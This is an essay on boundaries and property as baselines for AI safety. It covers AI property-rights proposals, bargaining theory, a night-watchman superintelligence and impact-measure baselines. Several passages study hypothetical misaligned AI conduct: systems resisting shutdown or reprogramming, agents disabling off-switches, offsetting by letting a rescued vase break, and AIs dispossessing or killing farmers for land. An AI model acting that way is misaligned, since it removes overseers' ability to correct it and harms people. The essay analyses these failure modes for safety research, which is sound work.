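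In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview on a podcast about AI safety research, for example, the AI writer Guive Assadi says that hunter-gatherers do not really have property rights, and that sharing kills is a good norm for them because success in hunting varies so much. The tribe ridicules and ostracizes a skilled hunter who insists on keeping his meat, and typically kills him if he still refuses to share. If a hungry member of the tribe took a piece of the hunter's meat while he slept, an AI that followed modern property law would treat this as theft, while one that followed the tribe's custom would conclude that the hunter had been withholding what belonged to everyone. The extended membrane fails the "whose" half of the test for inheritance until its designer chooses between these two rules.

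The choice also affects what counts as force. The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale argued in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) that enforcing property is coercion. The state will use force to stop a hungry man from taking food that belongs to someone else, and the owner will usually give it up only for money. If the man has no land or savings, he has to earn that money on terms an employer will accept, even though no law orders him to work. Hale did not conclude that property is wrong, because he thought that nearly all incomes depend on coercion and that calling an arrangement coercive is therefore not enough to condemn it.

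An AI guarding the farmer's barn might grab a hungry man's arm to stop him from taking a sack of grain. If boundaries cover only the body, only the AI has crossed one, but if they also cover property, the man crossed one first and the AI was defending the farmer. A libertarian would say that the farmer coerces nobody by keeping his own grain, but this reply works only if the grain is rightfully his. The AI could avoid the dispute by refusing to guard barns, but not if it has to protect everybody's boundaries.

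### Property rights for AI systems

Two recent proposals give property a different role in human safety by letting AI systems own it, in the hope that the systems would then have their own reasons to leave humans and human property alone.

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a 2026 article in the Virginia Law Review, consider artificial general intelligence, by which they mean highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable tasks. Under present law, such a system would belong to the company that made it. The company would want to switch it off or reprogram it if its goals only partly matched the company's, and the system would have reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would do better under peace. Simple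 payoffs illustrate this, with the humans' payoff first:

| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay peaceful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI stays peaceful, the humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If it attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by keeping the peace. The AI has the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1 each.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make ordinary contracts, hold property and bring basic tort claims (lawsuits for wrongful injury or damage), as corporations already can. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would not solve the problem, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue. Under ordinary contracts, humans might give an AI computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. If a long series of such trades raises each side's payoff from mutual peace from 3 to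 5, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner for a payoff of 4. Attacking is still the best response to an attack in this example, so peace also requires each side to expect the other to keep it.

They doubt that negative rights alone, such as an AI's right not to be shut down arbitrarily, would do as much. In their view, humans could not credibly promise to honour such rights as AIs grew more capable, and the rights would help one side roughly as much as they hurt the other. The same doubts apply to a bare agreement between humans and AIs to respect each other's boundaries, since it would consist of negative rights. These doubts apply less to davidad's plan, which aims to build the restraint into the AI instead of relying on its interests.

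The argument requires humans to begin with something AIs want. Computing power qualifies, but most people own very little of it. Many people have only their labour to sell, and some commentators expect advanced AI to make that worthless. Salib and Goldstein reply that humans may remain better than AIs at some tasks for longer than many expect. Even if they don't, humans may keep a comparative advantage, which means they give up less than an AI would by doing certain tasks.

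For example, suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or make 10 inspections of a data centre in an hour, while a woman can produce one design or make two inspections. An inspection takes the AI as long as ten designs, and takes her as long as half a design. If the AI gives her eight designs for each inspection, it gains two, and she gets sixteen designs an hour instead of one. Both gain from the trade, but she may still not earn enough to live on. If AIs also want the land on which her food grows, they may bid up its price until sixteen designs no longer buy a meal.

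Salib and Goldstein also discuss the worry that AIs would use their contract rights to gain power over humans. They answer that where the rights would make any difference, the expected effect is beneficial. They add that the law could then impose duties on AIs, since an AI with wealth has something to lose from a penalty. A duty not to buy up the food supply would address the example of data centres on the wheat fields. Legislators writing that duty would have to decide how much food other people may claim, and at what price.

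Assadi does not assume that AIs will want human labour. In his version, humans could be "pure rentiers" who live on income from land, companies and other investments. He would give property rights only to AIs with fairly consistent goals across different situations, which he thinks current systems lack. Such AIs could refuse work, earn wages and own anything a person can own. Humans would keep "basically anything except AI", including the companies that make the AIs. He compares this exception to slavery, since people once owned slaves along with their other property and no longer do.

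Assadi argues mainly that AIs would respect human property because they would depend on property themselves. He estimates that everything people own in Alaska is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, take it all and divide it up. He thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would fear being next, and people who expect to lose what they own have little reason to work. He also cites Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all land and factories. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their population.

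Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objected that these examples concern people who produce things. Robbing them removes their reason to work, but that deterrent would not protect humans who produce nothing. AIs could adopt a rule that protects every useful agent and dispossesses the rest, and no useful AI would then need to fear losing its own property.

Assadi replied that AIs that are productive now would expect newer systems to make them obsolete. Suppose there are three generations of AI, each more capable than the last. If they dispossess humans for being unproductive, the weakest generation can expect to lose its savings under the same rule once it becomes obsolete, so it has a reason to oppose the rule now. He added that even if humans lost a war, they could still destroy things the AIs valued.

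This is a reasonable answer to the rule Filan described, but it depends on continuing AI progress and on old systems keeping property after they stop being useful. Filan suggested that AIs might be upgraded indefinitely, because engineers can inspect and alter them much more easily than brains. Assadi asked why humans could not be upgraded too, perhaps as digital emulations. If neither humans nor AIs ever became obsolete, there would be no obsolete group to rob. If only AIs could keep up, they would have less reason to fear a precedent for robbing the obsolete.

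The comparison with slavery also creates a difficulty for Assadi, because abolition ended one class of property titles without destroying confidence in the others. His own scheme would do the same by ending human ownership of AIs. AIs might also hope to end human ownership of land, as a single exception that threatened no AI. Fear of losing their own property next would restrain them only if they expected the precedent to cover obsolete AIs as well as humans. Assadi argues against the prospect of a property system reserved for AIs, but historical cases of humans robbing other humans are weak evidence about whose property AIs would respect.

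Both proposals mostly accept existing property titles, which Rothbard criticized utilitarian economists for doing. Salib, Goldstein and Assadi have a better reason than the economists, because they want to prevent a war, not to show that the distribution is just. A settled list of owners may be more useful for preventing war than a fair one that everybody disputes. The fear of being next would protect the Alaskans' land whether or not their ancestors acquired it fairly.

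But a peace based on existing property titles protects people in proportion to what they own. Assadi's rentiers are humans as a group, and a group can own most of the world's land while many of its members own none. A woman with no land or shares, whose labour no AI would buy, could starve even if every AI respected every title. Giving her an equal share of the land at the start, or a guaranteed income from it, would prevent this. Either remedy would take something from the present owners, so its supporters would have to explain why she has a claim to it.

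## Boundaries as fallback positions in bargaining

In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is what each party gets if no agreement is reached, and it affects what they get if they do agree. A landowner can refuse an offer and live on her own harvest, for example, while a woman who owns no land or shares has to take whatever terms others offer her. Critch began his sequence, in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, by arguing that boundaries could supply the disagreement point.

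Critch's argument starts from the problem that game theory often cannot predict what players will do. The "folk theorems" show that when players meet repeatedly, or can talk and make commitments, a very large range of outcomes can be stable. Bargaining theory is meant to pick one outcome from those where neither party can do better without the other doing worse. The two bargaining rules Critch discusses, one by John Nash and one by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, both require a fixed disagreement point.

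### Dividing ten sacks of grain

Nash's rule selects the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains:

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utilities under the agreement, d₁ and d₂ are their utilities if talks fail, and neither party may end up below its fallback.

Suppose Ann and Ben can grow 10 sacks of grain by working together, and each values every sack equally, so sacks can stand for units of utility. If neither can grow anything alone, the disagreement point is (0, 0). The product of their gains is then largest when each gets 5 sacks.

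Now suppose that Ann has a plough and could grow 4 sacks without Ben. From (4, 0), Nash's rule gives her 7 sacks and Ben 3, so that each gains 3 and the product is 9. An equal split would give gains of 1 and 5, with a product of only 5. In this example, each party gets their fallback plus half of what cooperation adds, so Ann's share is

u₁ = (10 + d₁ − d₂) / 2

Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, which gives both parties the same fraction of the most they could have gained, leads to the same divisions here.

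Utility theory does not determine the disagreement point. The standard axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern leave the zero and the unit of each person's utility scale open, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Adding 4 to all of Ann's utilities changes none of her preferences. But someone who took zero on her new scale as her fallback would maximise (s + 4)(10 − s), where s is the number of sacks she gets, and would give her 3 sacks instead of 5. The fallback therefore has to come from facts about what would happen to Ann and Ben if they failed to agree, and their preferences do not include those facts.

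### Threats and a home to go to

Negotiators call a party's fallback its BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Critch points out that a BATNA is often not constant, because what happens in the talks can affect what happens after they fail. For example, someone who receives an unacceptable threat during a business negotiation might have the other party arrested instead of going home. In *BATNAs in negotiation*, Sebenius criticises descriptions of the BATNA as an outside option that does not depend on the other side.

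Nash addressed this limitation in 1953, three years after he proposed his solution. In his later model, each party first commits to a threat that it will carry out if they fail to agree, and the two threats determine the disagreement point.

Suppose that neither party has a plough, but Ann can burn Ben's winter stores. Doing so would lose her 1 sack and him 4. If Ben has no threat of his own, the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−1, −4). Ann's share rises from 5 sacks to 6.5, although she burns nothing. By the formula above, a threat increases the share of the person making it whenever carrying it out would hurt the other party more than it would hurt them.

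*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, a post by Diffractor, finds the same incentive in a related rule called the coco value. Under this rule, people profit from inventing worse ways to hurt each other, even if they never use them. If Ann could do something that costs her nothing and that Ben would pay $1,000 to avoid, the rule would give her an extra $500.

A boundary can remove this incentive. If Ann cannot get into Ben's barn, she cannot threaten to burn his stores, and the disagreement point returns to (0, 0). Critch says that for many people, the protected place is their home. Norms against threatening attacks and meddling in what people do at home give each party a stable fallback, which is to go home and do their own thing. This benefit does not depend on whether Ann or Ben deserves more grain.

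But a boundary also protects whatever is inside it. Suppose Ben steals Ann's plough and locks it in his barn. He can now grow 4 sacks alone and she can grow none, so the disagreement point changes from (4, 0) to (0, 4), and Nash's rule gives Ann 3 sacks and Ben 7. Ben has gained the 4 sacks the plough could produce. An AI mediator that treated everyone's home as their fallback would preserve the whole gain from the theft, just as an AI that protects statistical boundaries would guard stolen coins in Ben's safe.

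Critch says that to identify a BATNA we must ask what protections already exist when the talks begin. He suggests three questions. Does a physically strong boundary already separate the agents? If not, does a social convention protect the boundary? If not, would the agents have agreed to respect each other's boundaries behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which agent they would be?

The last question could protect someone whom neither strength nor custom protects, such as a slave. People who did not know whether they would be slaves or masters would probably agree that nobody may whip anyone. But the earlier questions take priority. If a master has a strong wall around land that his slaves cleared, he already gets the land as his fallback under the first question, so nobody asks what he and the slaves would have agreed to without knowing their positions.

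This order makes sense for predicting what people will do, since a man behind a strong wall can refuse to share. But Critch also wants to describe how agents *should* reach agreements, and for that he would need to explain why a wall should count before a fair agreement does.

Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Critch's post, suggested that a fallback could include further bargaining. If a deal would violate someone's boundaries, the encounter moves from trade towards conflict, and the parties may then bargain again behind tighter and less comfortable boundaries. For example, two states whose talks about a border fail might still agree not to bomb each other's cities. Each of these bargains has its own disagreement point, so a mediator who wants a single fallback has to choose at which stage to measure it.

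Diffractor proposes a way to exclude some threats without relying on walls. The disagreement point would be an equilibrium, in which each party's fallback is the best it could do for itself given what the other does. Ann would lose a sack by burning Ben's stores, so if talks had really failed she would leave them alone, and her threat would not count. But many games have several equilibria, and the proposal has no principled way to choose a fair one. A reader suggested comparing the post with Critch's. Protected boundaries might help to narrow the choice, but they would not make it fair, because using the stolen plough is also the best Ben could do for himself.

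### Buchanan's anarchy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the situation before any agreement as one of the two fundamental elements of a social contract. Philosophers and economists have therefore had to decide whether people should enter the bargaining with everything they can hold on to or only with what they acquired fairly.

The economist James Buchanan, in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), starts from what each person can hold in anarchy. Torek's *Liberties, Not Rights* (1994) describes Buchanan's simplified world, in which two people each receive a fixed amount of a scarce good and can put effort into taking the other's share and defending their own. Buchanan calls the stable result the "natural distribution". Both people would benefit from an agreement to end the raiding, and they bargain from that distribution.

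Suppose Ann and Ben each receive 5 units. Ann uses 1 unit to raid Ben and takes 3 from him, while Ben uses 1 on defence. The natural distribution is 7 for Ann and 1 for Ben, and the fighting wastes 2. If they make peace starting from that distribution, Nash's rule gives Ann 8 units and Ben 2. Ben then hands over 3 of the 5 units he receives, and in return Ann stops raiding.

Buchanan's starting point needs no theory of entitlement, because an observer could in principle calculate it from how well each person could fight. It also explains why Ann would sign, since she would refuse any deal that gave her less than 7, but it rewards her for being good at raiding.

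In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) rejects starting from this point or from the parties' most effective threats. Torek reports that one of his reasons is that Ben would be irrational to keep the agreement. Ann could enforce it only by threatening to return to the natural distribution, and Gauthier calls this threat unreal because a return would benefit nobody.

In this example, his argument is weaker than it sounds. Going back to 7 and 1 would be worse for both than 8 and 2, but once Ben stops paying, Ann would get 7 units by raiding and only 5 by leaving him alone, so she has good reason to carry out the threat. Gauthier's better argument is that paying a former raider invites other people to raid before they bargain.

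### Masters and slaves

Gauthier illustrates his view with a story about masters who keep slaves by force. Coercion is expensive for the masters and painful for the slaves, so both would gain if the masters stopped using it and the slaves kept serving voluntarily. Gauthier argues that the freed slaves would have no good reason to keep such a bargain, because its terms were attractive only compared with the coercion that has ended. A blog post also called *Morals by Agreement* (2009) quotes his summary, in which someone whose produce has been seized may be compelled to accept a deal but "will not voluntarily comply".

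Suppose a master and a slave could produce 10 units by cooperating freely. Under slavery the master gets 6 and the slave 1, and coercion uses up the other 3. If they bargained from (6, 1) under Nash's rule, the master would get 7.5 and the slave 2.5. Gauthier wants to remove what the master gained by worsening the slave's position. If each could produce 2 units in a world without the other, the disagreement point becomes (2, 2) and each gets 5. Gauthier uses his own bargaining rule, but it gives the same divisions here.

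He calls his constraint the proviso, after John Locke's requirement that people who take land leave "enough, and as good" for others. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints?*, quotes the central formulation, which forbids bettering one's own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's. The baseline is what each person could expect if the other were absent. A master who forces a slave to work betters himself with labour he would not have if the slave were absent, and worsens the situation of the slave, who would be free if the master were absent. The proviso therefore forbids slavery.

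Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman doubt that self-interested people would hold out for this starting point, because they think it is almost never rational to refuse unfair terms. In the example, the slave gets 2.5 units by accepting the unfair bargain and only 1 by refusing it. To meet this objection, *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* (Koons 1994) proposes amending Gauthier's account of when people should comply. A reputation for refusing unfair terms could also be worth having if it discouraged masters from taking slaves, but it does not help a slave whose master never expected to need his consent.

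Gauthier's constraint settles people's rights before they bargain, and Lehning notes that Gauthier says so explicitly. Lehning finds this odd in a theory that is supposed to derive morality from agreement, and suggests adding an earlier agreement about the rights themselves. But that agreement would need its own disagreement point. Critch's proposal has the same structure, since his boundaries also have to be in place before the bargaining starts.

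### What the other party's absence leaves out

Torek objects that the absence baseline protects much less than Gauthier thinks. Gauthier thinks Ben may keep the goods that fall on him in Buchanan's world. But if Ben were absent, those goods would land on the ground and Ann would eventually find them. Taking them from Ben leaves her no better off than she would be without him, so Gauthier's proviso does not forbid it.

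The same reasoning applies to land. According to Gauthier, someone who farms a plot has a right to full compensation if others take the produce. Torek replies that a person who would otherwise have farmed that plot, and now has to farm a poorer one, may take enough of the produce to make up the difference without compensating the farmer, because she is only restoring the position she would have had in the farmer's absence.

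The proviso therefore protects Ben against people who want to use him, but not against people who want him out of the way. Suppose an AI wants farmland for data centres and needs nothing from the farmers. Driving them off the land would make them worse off, but the AI would be no better off than if they were absent, since the land would then be available anyway. The proviso permits this, and it would also permit the AI to kill the farmers if they refused to leave.

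Gauthier accepts a milder result of this kind. In an example that Torek repeats, someone living upstream dumps waste in a river and harms a person downstream. If they interact in no other way, the polluter has not violated the proviso, because he would be just as well off if nobody lived downstream. A rule against crossing bodily boundaries is stricter. It would forbid the AI to kill the farmers and the upstream neighbour to poison anyone, whether or not they benefited from the harm. Critch's boundaries are a better starting point than Gauthier's baseline for keeping people alive, but they do not determine who may keep the farmland.

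Gauthier also relies on a rough equality between the parties. He argues that cooperation without the proviso tends to be unstable, and to depend on ideologies, entrenched historical factors and differences in technology that undermine the equal rationality his morality requires. A superintelligent AI would have an enormous technological advantage and might expect no benefit from cooperating with people. Torek notes that Gauthier considers the proviso rational only for those who expect such a benefit. An AI in that position would respect human fallbacks only if its designers had built it to do so, and they would have to decide which fallbacks to protect.

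### A watchman that keeps the peace

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a July 2025 proposal by the AI alignment researcher Eric Neyman, takes up this task for whole countries. An ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is an AI far more capable than any human. Neyman imagines that researchers have learned how to align such systems, but that the United States and China are racing to build one and might go to war. He proposes that the leading powers agree to build a single ASI with the narrow job of keeping world peace. He learned only after writing the post that davidad and Eric Drexler had considered something very similar in 2022.

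The watchman would stop invasions, genocides, large-scale bioterrorism and attempts to build superintelligences that are not aligned to it. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would warn Russia that the attack would fail. If Russia persisted, the watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anybody. It would leave ordinary crimes to national governments. Neyman hopes it would not lock in the future, because it "doesn't decide how to allocate the universe or anything like that".

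If the watchman leaves ordinary crime to governments, it avoids most disputes about fields and stolen goods. But by keeping the peace, it changes what each country gets if negotiations fail, and therefore what each gets if they succeed.

Suppose two countries dispute an oilfield worth 10 units. The stronger one would win a war with probability 0.7, and each side would lose 3 units by fighting, whoever won. War would be worth 7 − 3 = 4 to the stronger country and 3 − 3 = 0 to the weaker one. If they will go to war unless they agree, they bargain from (4, 0). The table shows what happens if the watchman rules out war and the designers choose different fallbacks.

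| If talks fail | Stronger country's fallback | Weaker country's fallback | Division under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| They fight | 4 | 0 | 7 and 3 |
| Neither may use the field | 0 | 0 | 5 and 5 |
| The stronger country keeps it | 10 | 0 | 10 and 0 |
| The weaker country keeps it | 0 | 10 | 0 and 10 |

The watchman never announces a division, but it has to enforce one of the last three fallbacks, and its choice determines who gets the oil. A commenter on Neyman's post argued that war as a last resort shapes geopolitics today, so what replaces it matters a great deal. The commenter thought a reasonable fallback on Earth would probably be whatever countries would get with present property rights and no war.

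This is a status-quo baseline, and it is practical because governments already keep registers and maps, and most borders are not in dispute. It also gives a country no reason to improve its weapons before negotiating. Like Buchanan's starting point, however, it accepts the results of past force. A country that seized the oilfield the year before the watchman was built would keep it, but a country that planned to wait another year could not seize it.

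The baseline would also depend on the watchman's power. *on owning galaxies*, an essay about property after superintelligence, argues that property rights always rest on some level of violence and power, and that they would not survive the arrival of a much more powerful AI. It describes these rights as entries in government databases that people already routinely ignore. This conflicts with the argument on AXRP that AIs would value the property system too much to undermine it. Neyman's plan does not have to settle the disagreement, since a watchman that no one could defeat would enforce property titles itself, but the watchman would have to know which titles to enforce.

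### Taiwan and extortion

Neyman acknowledges that Taiwan would be a sticking point. He thinks the watchman should ideally prevent a Chinese invasion, but that the powers might have to add an explicit exception to get China's agreement. If talks about Taiwan's status then failed, Taiwan would face the threat of war, whereas without the exception it would continue to govern itself. Either choice would therefore affect all later negotiations between Taipei and Beijing.

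A statistical test might well draw a boundary around Taiwan, which has its own government, army and economy, but Beijing could accept that result and still claim the island. Another commenter asked what the watchman should do if the Chinese government sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. The officers would be enforcing the law if the island belongs to China and invading if it does not. The instruction to keep the peace fits both descriptions, so by itself it fails the "whose" half of the test for inheritance.

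Neyman expects the major powers to settle foreseeable disputes by compromise before they build the watchman. He compares this with the drafting of the US Constitution, when the states agreed despite their differences over representation and the slave trade. The comparison shows that a wide range of compromises can be better for every party than no agreement. It also shows that a compromise can exclude people it affects. The delegates of 1787 barred Congress from ending the import of slaves before 1808, and no slave had a vote on it. An exception for Taiwan could likewise suit the US and Chinese governments even if no one in Taiwan consented.

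For disputes that nobody foresaw, Neyman suggests either a panel of people or AIs, or an instruction to follow a fair bargain between the world powers "in proportion to how much power they have". He adds that this wording probably needs to be more precise. As it stands, the instruction resembles Buchanan's starting point, because a country with a stronger army would get better terms even though the watchman forbids it to fight.

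The watchman would also prevent "underhanded" negotiating tactics. In Neyman's example, the United States threatens to draw many pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. Drawing the pictures crosses no border and physically injures no one, so a rule about boundaries would not obviously forbid it. Another commenter objected that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, because they use leverage to change what the other side does.

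Diffractor's idea of an equilibrium fallback can separate some of these cases without a theory of rights. If talks had failed, the United States would gain nothing from drawing the pictures, so the watchman could treat the proposal as extortion. But the test permits threats that would be profitable to carry out. Suppose a country says it will dam a river unless its downstream neighbour pays. If it wants the dam for electricity anyway, building it is its best option without a deal. Whether the demand is extortion or a fair offer to give up the dam then depends on who has a right to the water.

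### Claims to space

Present property rights provide even less guidance beyond Earth. The commenter who proposed them as a fallback said that doing something similar for unclaimed resources, such as those in space, seems hard. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from appropriating territory there, but it has no rule for dividing the galaxy if they become able to use it.

Neyman wants the watchman to block premature claims. He imagines that in 1700 England gave the other major powers all of Canada in exchange for the Milky Way outside the Earth. He thinks such a treaty would be illegitimate today, because the powers of 1700 did not speak for people now alive or not yet born, and did not understand how much they were giving up. If Singapore made a similar deal and sent probes to settle its part of the galaxy, the watchman should stop the probes.

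A critic replied that this duty is unnecessary because people would ignore such a claim. In the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas, Spain and Portugal divided the lands outside Europe between them, but they frequently renegotiated the division and the rest of the world almost completely ignored it. This precedent is good evidence about a world in which rivals can send their own ships and soldiers. It is less reassuring under a watchman that stops countries from fighting over territory, because Singapore's rivals might then be unable to remove its probes once they arrived.

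Blocking the probes would prevent this, but it would also create a fallback in which nobody gets any of the galaxy until there is an agreement. Suppose only two countries have to agree, one with a billion people and the other with ten million. If each can veto any division and values every star equally, Nash's rule gives each country half, so a citizen of the small country gets a hundred times as much as a citizen of the large one. Equal shares for everyone now alive would give the large country 99%. Letting countries keep whatever they reach first could give everything to the country with the best rockets.

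A country that expected to reach the stars first might therefore refuse to support a watchman that held it back. The commenter who raised the problem of fallbacks warned that major powers might object to any version that left them worse off than they expected to be without it. The commenter added that large enough gains from peace could still make a compromise possible, but the designers might have to answer difficult questions early that Neyman hopes to leave for later.

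The numbers in these examples also depend on twice as much of a resource being twice as valuable. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Critch's post, doubted that this holds for the largest stakes, such as superintelligences deciding how to use the resources of the cosmos. If most people would be almost as happy with one galaxy as with a thousand, the powers could satisfy them and still have nearly everything left to divide. A compromise would then be easier to reach, but people not yet born could not take part in it. Neyman does not have a worked-out account of how the watchman should open parts of space to claims over time. To write one, the designers would have to decide how much to hold back for those future people, whose claims are not in any current property register.

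## How impact measures face the same choice of baseline

AI safety researchers had to choose baselines for impact measures several years before Critch and davidad wrote about boundaries. Impact measures penalise an AI system for unnecessary changes to the world. The usual illustration is a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in its path. If its designers reward it only for reaching the other side quickly, it will break the vase. The designers could add a rule about vases, but they could not list everything else the robot might damage.

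The hope behind impact measures is close to davidad's. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who developed one of the best-known measures, described it on AXRP in 2021 as "minimalistic value alignment". Human values are hard to specify, but a general rule such as "have little impact" might be easier to specify. An AI that followed such a rule would at least avoid catastrophe if it misunderstood its task.

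### Distance from a baseline

In its general form, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write it, the agent's total reward is the reward for its task minus a weighted penalty:

Total reward = r(s, a) − β · d(s′; b)

Here r(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that results, b is the baseline state, d measures how far s′ deviates from b, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

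Krakovna and colleagues' own deviation measure is relative reachability. It asks how many states of the world the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach, or can reach only more slowly:

d(s′; b) = (1/|S|) Σ max( R(b; y) − R(s′; y), 0 )

The sum runs over every possible state y, and |S| is the number of states. R(x; y) is the highest expected value of γᴺ that the agent can achieve, where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. If the discount γ is below 1, slower routes count for less. If γ is 1, only the chance of ever reaching y matters.

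Suppose γ is 1 and the vase is intact in 60 of a small world's 100 states. A robot that breaks it loses access to those 60, so the deviation is 0.6. With β at 10, the penalty for breaking the vase is 6 points, so a robot that could save 1 point by taking the direct route will walk around the vase instead. It will still break eggs for an omelette worth 50 points, even if breaking them carries the same penalty. A flat ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette too.

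Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, use a broader measure. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task and penalise any change in how well it could pursue them:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Total reward = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward of kind i that the agent could expect to collect after action a, R is the task reward, ∅ is doing nothing, and λ is the weight. Suppose an action lowers the reward the agent could get for one goal from 10 to 4 and raises it for another from 5 to 8. The changes of 6 and 3 add up to 9, and dividing by the original total of 15 gives 0.6.

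Relative reachability would ignore the second change because it counts only losses. Turner and colleagues also count gains, so that an agent is penalized for disabling its off-switch. Doing so lets the agent keep many abilities it would have lost in a shutdown, which a measure of losses alone would not penalize.

Neither formula depends on who owns the vase or whether anyone likes it. But both require a baseline.

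### A vase on a conveyor belt

Suppose a conveyor belt is carrying a vase towards its far end, where the vase will fall and break.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, meaning how things were when the designers switched the robot on. A potter might put the vase on the belt because she wants the pieces for a mosaic, while the robot only has to cross the room. This baseline would penalize the robot when the vase breaks, because the vase was whole at the start, even though the robot did not break it. The robot could avoid the penalty by taking the vase off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. The same baseline would give the robot a reason to stop people from eating their lunch, because eating is irreversible.

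An inaction baseline removes this incentive by comparing the world with what would have happened if the robot had never acted. The vase would have broken in that case too, so the robot can leave it to the potter.

This penalty backfires when the robot's task is to save the vase. Suppose the robot gets 50 points for lifting the vase off the belt and loses 1 point for every later step at which the vase is whole but would have been broken. With ten steps left, keeping the vase safe leaves it with 40 points. Putting the vase back and letting it break within two steps leaves it with 48. The robot therefore rescues the vase, collects the reward and then lets the vase break, which researchers call offsetting.

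Turner and colleagues avoid this problem with a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, it will stay off if the robot does nothing, so the robot gains nothing by putting it back.

But in its simplest form, this baseline misses delayed effects. If the robot places a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, so the robot receives little or no penalty. By the time the vase falls, it would fall even if the robot did nothing more, so the breakage is part of the baseline. Turner et al. and Krakovna et al. both fix this by having the agent predict two futures, one in which it takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start. The vase breaks only in the first, so the robot is penalized for the breakage when it puts the vase on the belt.

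### Undoing one's own effects

This repair leaves a gap, which Krakovna described in her later work with the example of a robot that goes shopping. The robot has to open the front door to leave the house, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The robot predicts this and is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Since the stepwise baseline now includes an open door, closing it counts as a new change, and the robot may be penalized for that too.

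An AI driver with the same penalty could kill someone. Suppose it accelerates towards a crossing where a pedestrian is about to step into the road. It is penalised for the predicted collision when it accelerates. From then on, the baseline includes the collision, so hitting the pedestrian adds no further penalty, while braking counts as a deviation.

Krakovna concluded that designers face a trade-off. The stepwise baseline removes every incentive to undo earlier actions, which stops the robot from breaking a vase it has rescued, but some earlier actions need undoing. An inaction baseline that runs from the start gives the robot a reason to close the door, which would have been shut if the robot had never acted, but also a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

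Her proposed solution was to keep the inaction baseline and have the task reward prevent the bad kind of offsetting. Instead of 50 points for the rescue, the robot might get 5 points for every step at which the vase is safe. With ten steps left, the robot would earn 50 points and lose 10 if it kept the vase safe, but earn only 10 and lose 2 if it let the vase break after two steps. It would then have a reason both to keep the vase safe and to close the door.

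*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) raises three objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent pursue the finished state and ignore the harm that comes with it. Second, many tasks have no finished state, because the agent receives its reward along the way. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off. The paper concludes that the field needs a new baseline that prevents bad offsetting while still permitting good offsetting.

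Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised another problem with Krakovna. If an AI finds a cure for cancer, people live longer and do countless things that differ from the baseline, and the designers cannot write a reward for each one. Krakovna agreed that this was hard and suggested resetting the baseline whenever the agent completes a task, but said this felt "a bit hacky". She thought the stepwise baseline was the wrong choice but didn't know what should replace it.

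*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review that lists "the baseline problem" as the first of three parts of the subject, suggests a compromise. The agent would choose a plan for a limited period and compare it with doing nothing for that period. Such an agent would close the door before leaving but would not try to reverse what it did years ago. Naiff and Goel give a good reason for the limit: people may have made decisions that rely on the old change. But somebody has to choose the length of the period, much as somebody using davidad's test has to decide when Carl's first wall is old enough to count as background.

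### The gridworld experiments

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tested these ideas mainly in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. Krakovna and colleagues built or borrowed several, each designed to expose one kind of bad behaviour. In the first, a box blocks the agent's way, and if the agent takes the shortest route, it pushes the box into a corner where nobody can retrieve it. In the second, a belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry human, and the agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish away. In the third, the vase is on the belt.

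They trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 rounds under each combination of baseline and deviation measure and averaged the results over 20 runs. On their scale, 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is the behaviour each world was meant to detect. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi away from the human and scored 0 with the starting-state baseline, but left it alone and scored close to 1 with either inaction baseline. With the ordinary inaction baseline, agents using discounted relative reachability rescued the vase and then put it back, scoring 0. The stepwise baseline prevented this.

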